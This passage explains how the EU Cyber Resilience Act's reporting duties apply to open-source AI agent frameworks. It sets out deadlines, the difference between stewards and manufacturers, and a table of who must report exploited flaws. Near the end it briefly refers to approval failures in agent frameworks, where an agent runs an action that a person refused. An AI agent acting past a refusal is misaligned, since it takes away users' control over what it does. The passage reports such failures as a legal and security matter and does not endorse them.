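The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and devices supplied commercially in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and about severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within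 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

Whether this applies to an open-source framework depends mainly on who publishes it and how they make money. The European Commission distinguishes manufacturers from "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives more detail in its summary of the non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July.

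| Who | Status under the Act | Duty to report exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who contributes code but doesn't control releases | Outside the Act | None |
| An individual who publishes a framework for free | Generally outside the Act | None |
| An organisation that gives sustained support to a free framework intended for commercial use | Steward | Apparently from 11 December 2027 |
| A person or company that charges for a framework | Manufacturer | Since 11 September 2026 |
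| A company that builds a free framework into a product it sells | Manufacturer of that product | Since 11 September 2026 |

Stewards' duties are in Article 24, which applies from 11 December 2027 according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*. This date is easy to get wrong because the Commission lists reporting among stewards' duties without saying when they start. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets earlier dates for Article 14, on manufacturers' reporting, and for one other chapter. Stewards don't face administrative fines for breaking the rules.

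A free framework can count as a commercial product if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. Accepting donations or offering optional paid support doesn't normally make it commercial. A company that offers both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one and a manufacturer for the paid one.

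According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act fully applies, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search these older products for flaws, but they must report an exploited one if they learn of it.

Even if the frameworks had been commercial products, the duty would have covered few of the approval failures in this record, because researchers found most of them and the advisories rarely mention attacks. Reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't automatically become public. Agents that run entirely on a provider's servers usually fall outside the Act, because it covers software that people install or operate themselves.

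The rules that start in December 2027 may matter more for open-source agents, because manufacturers will then have to exercise due diligence over the open-source components in their products. A company that builds an agent framework into its software could, for example, ask the maintainers for evidence that a refused action never runs on any path its customers use.
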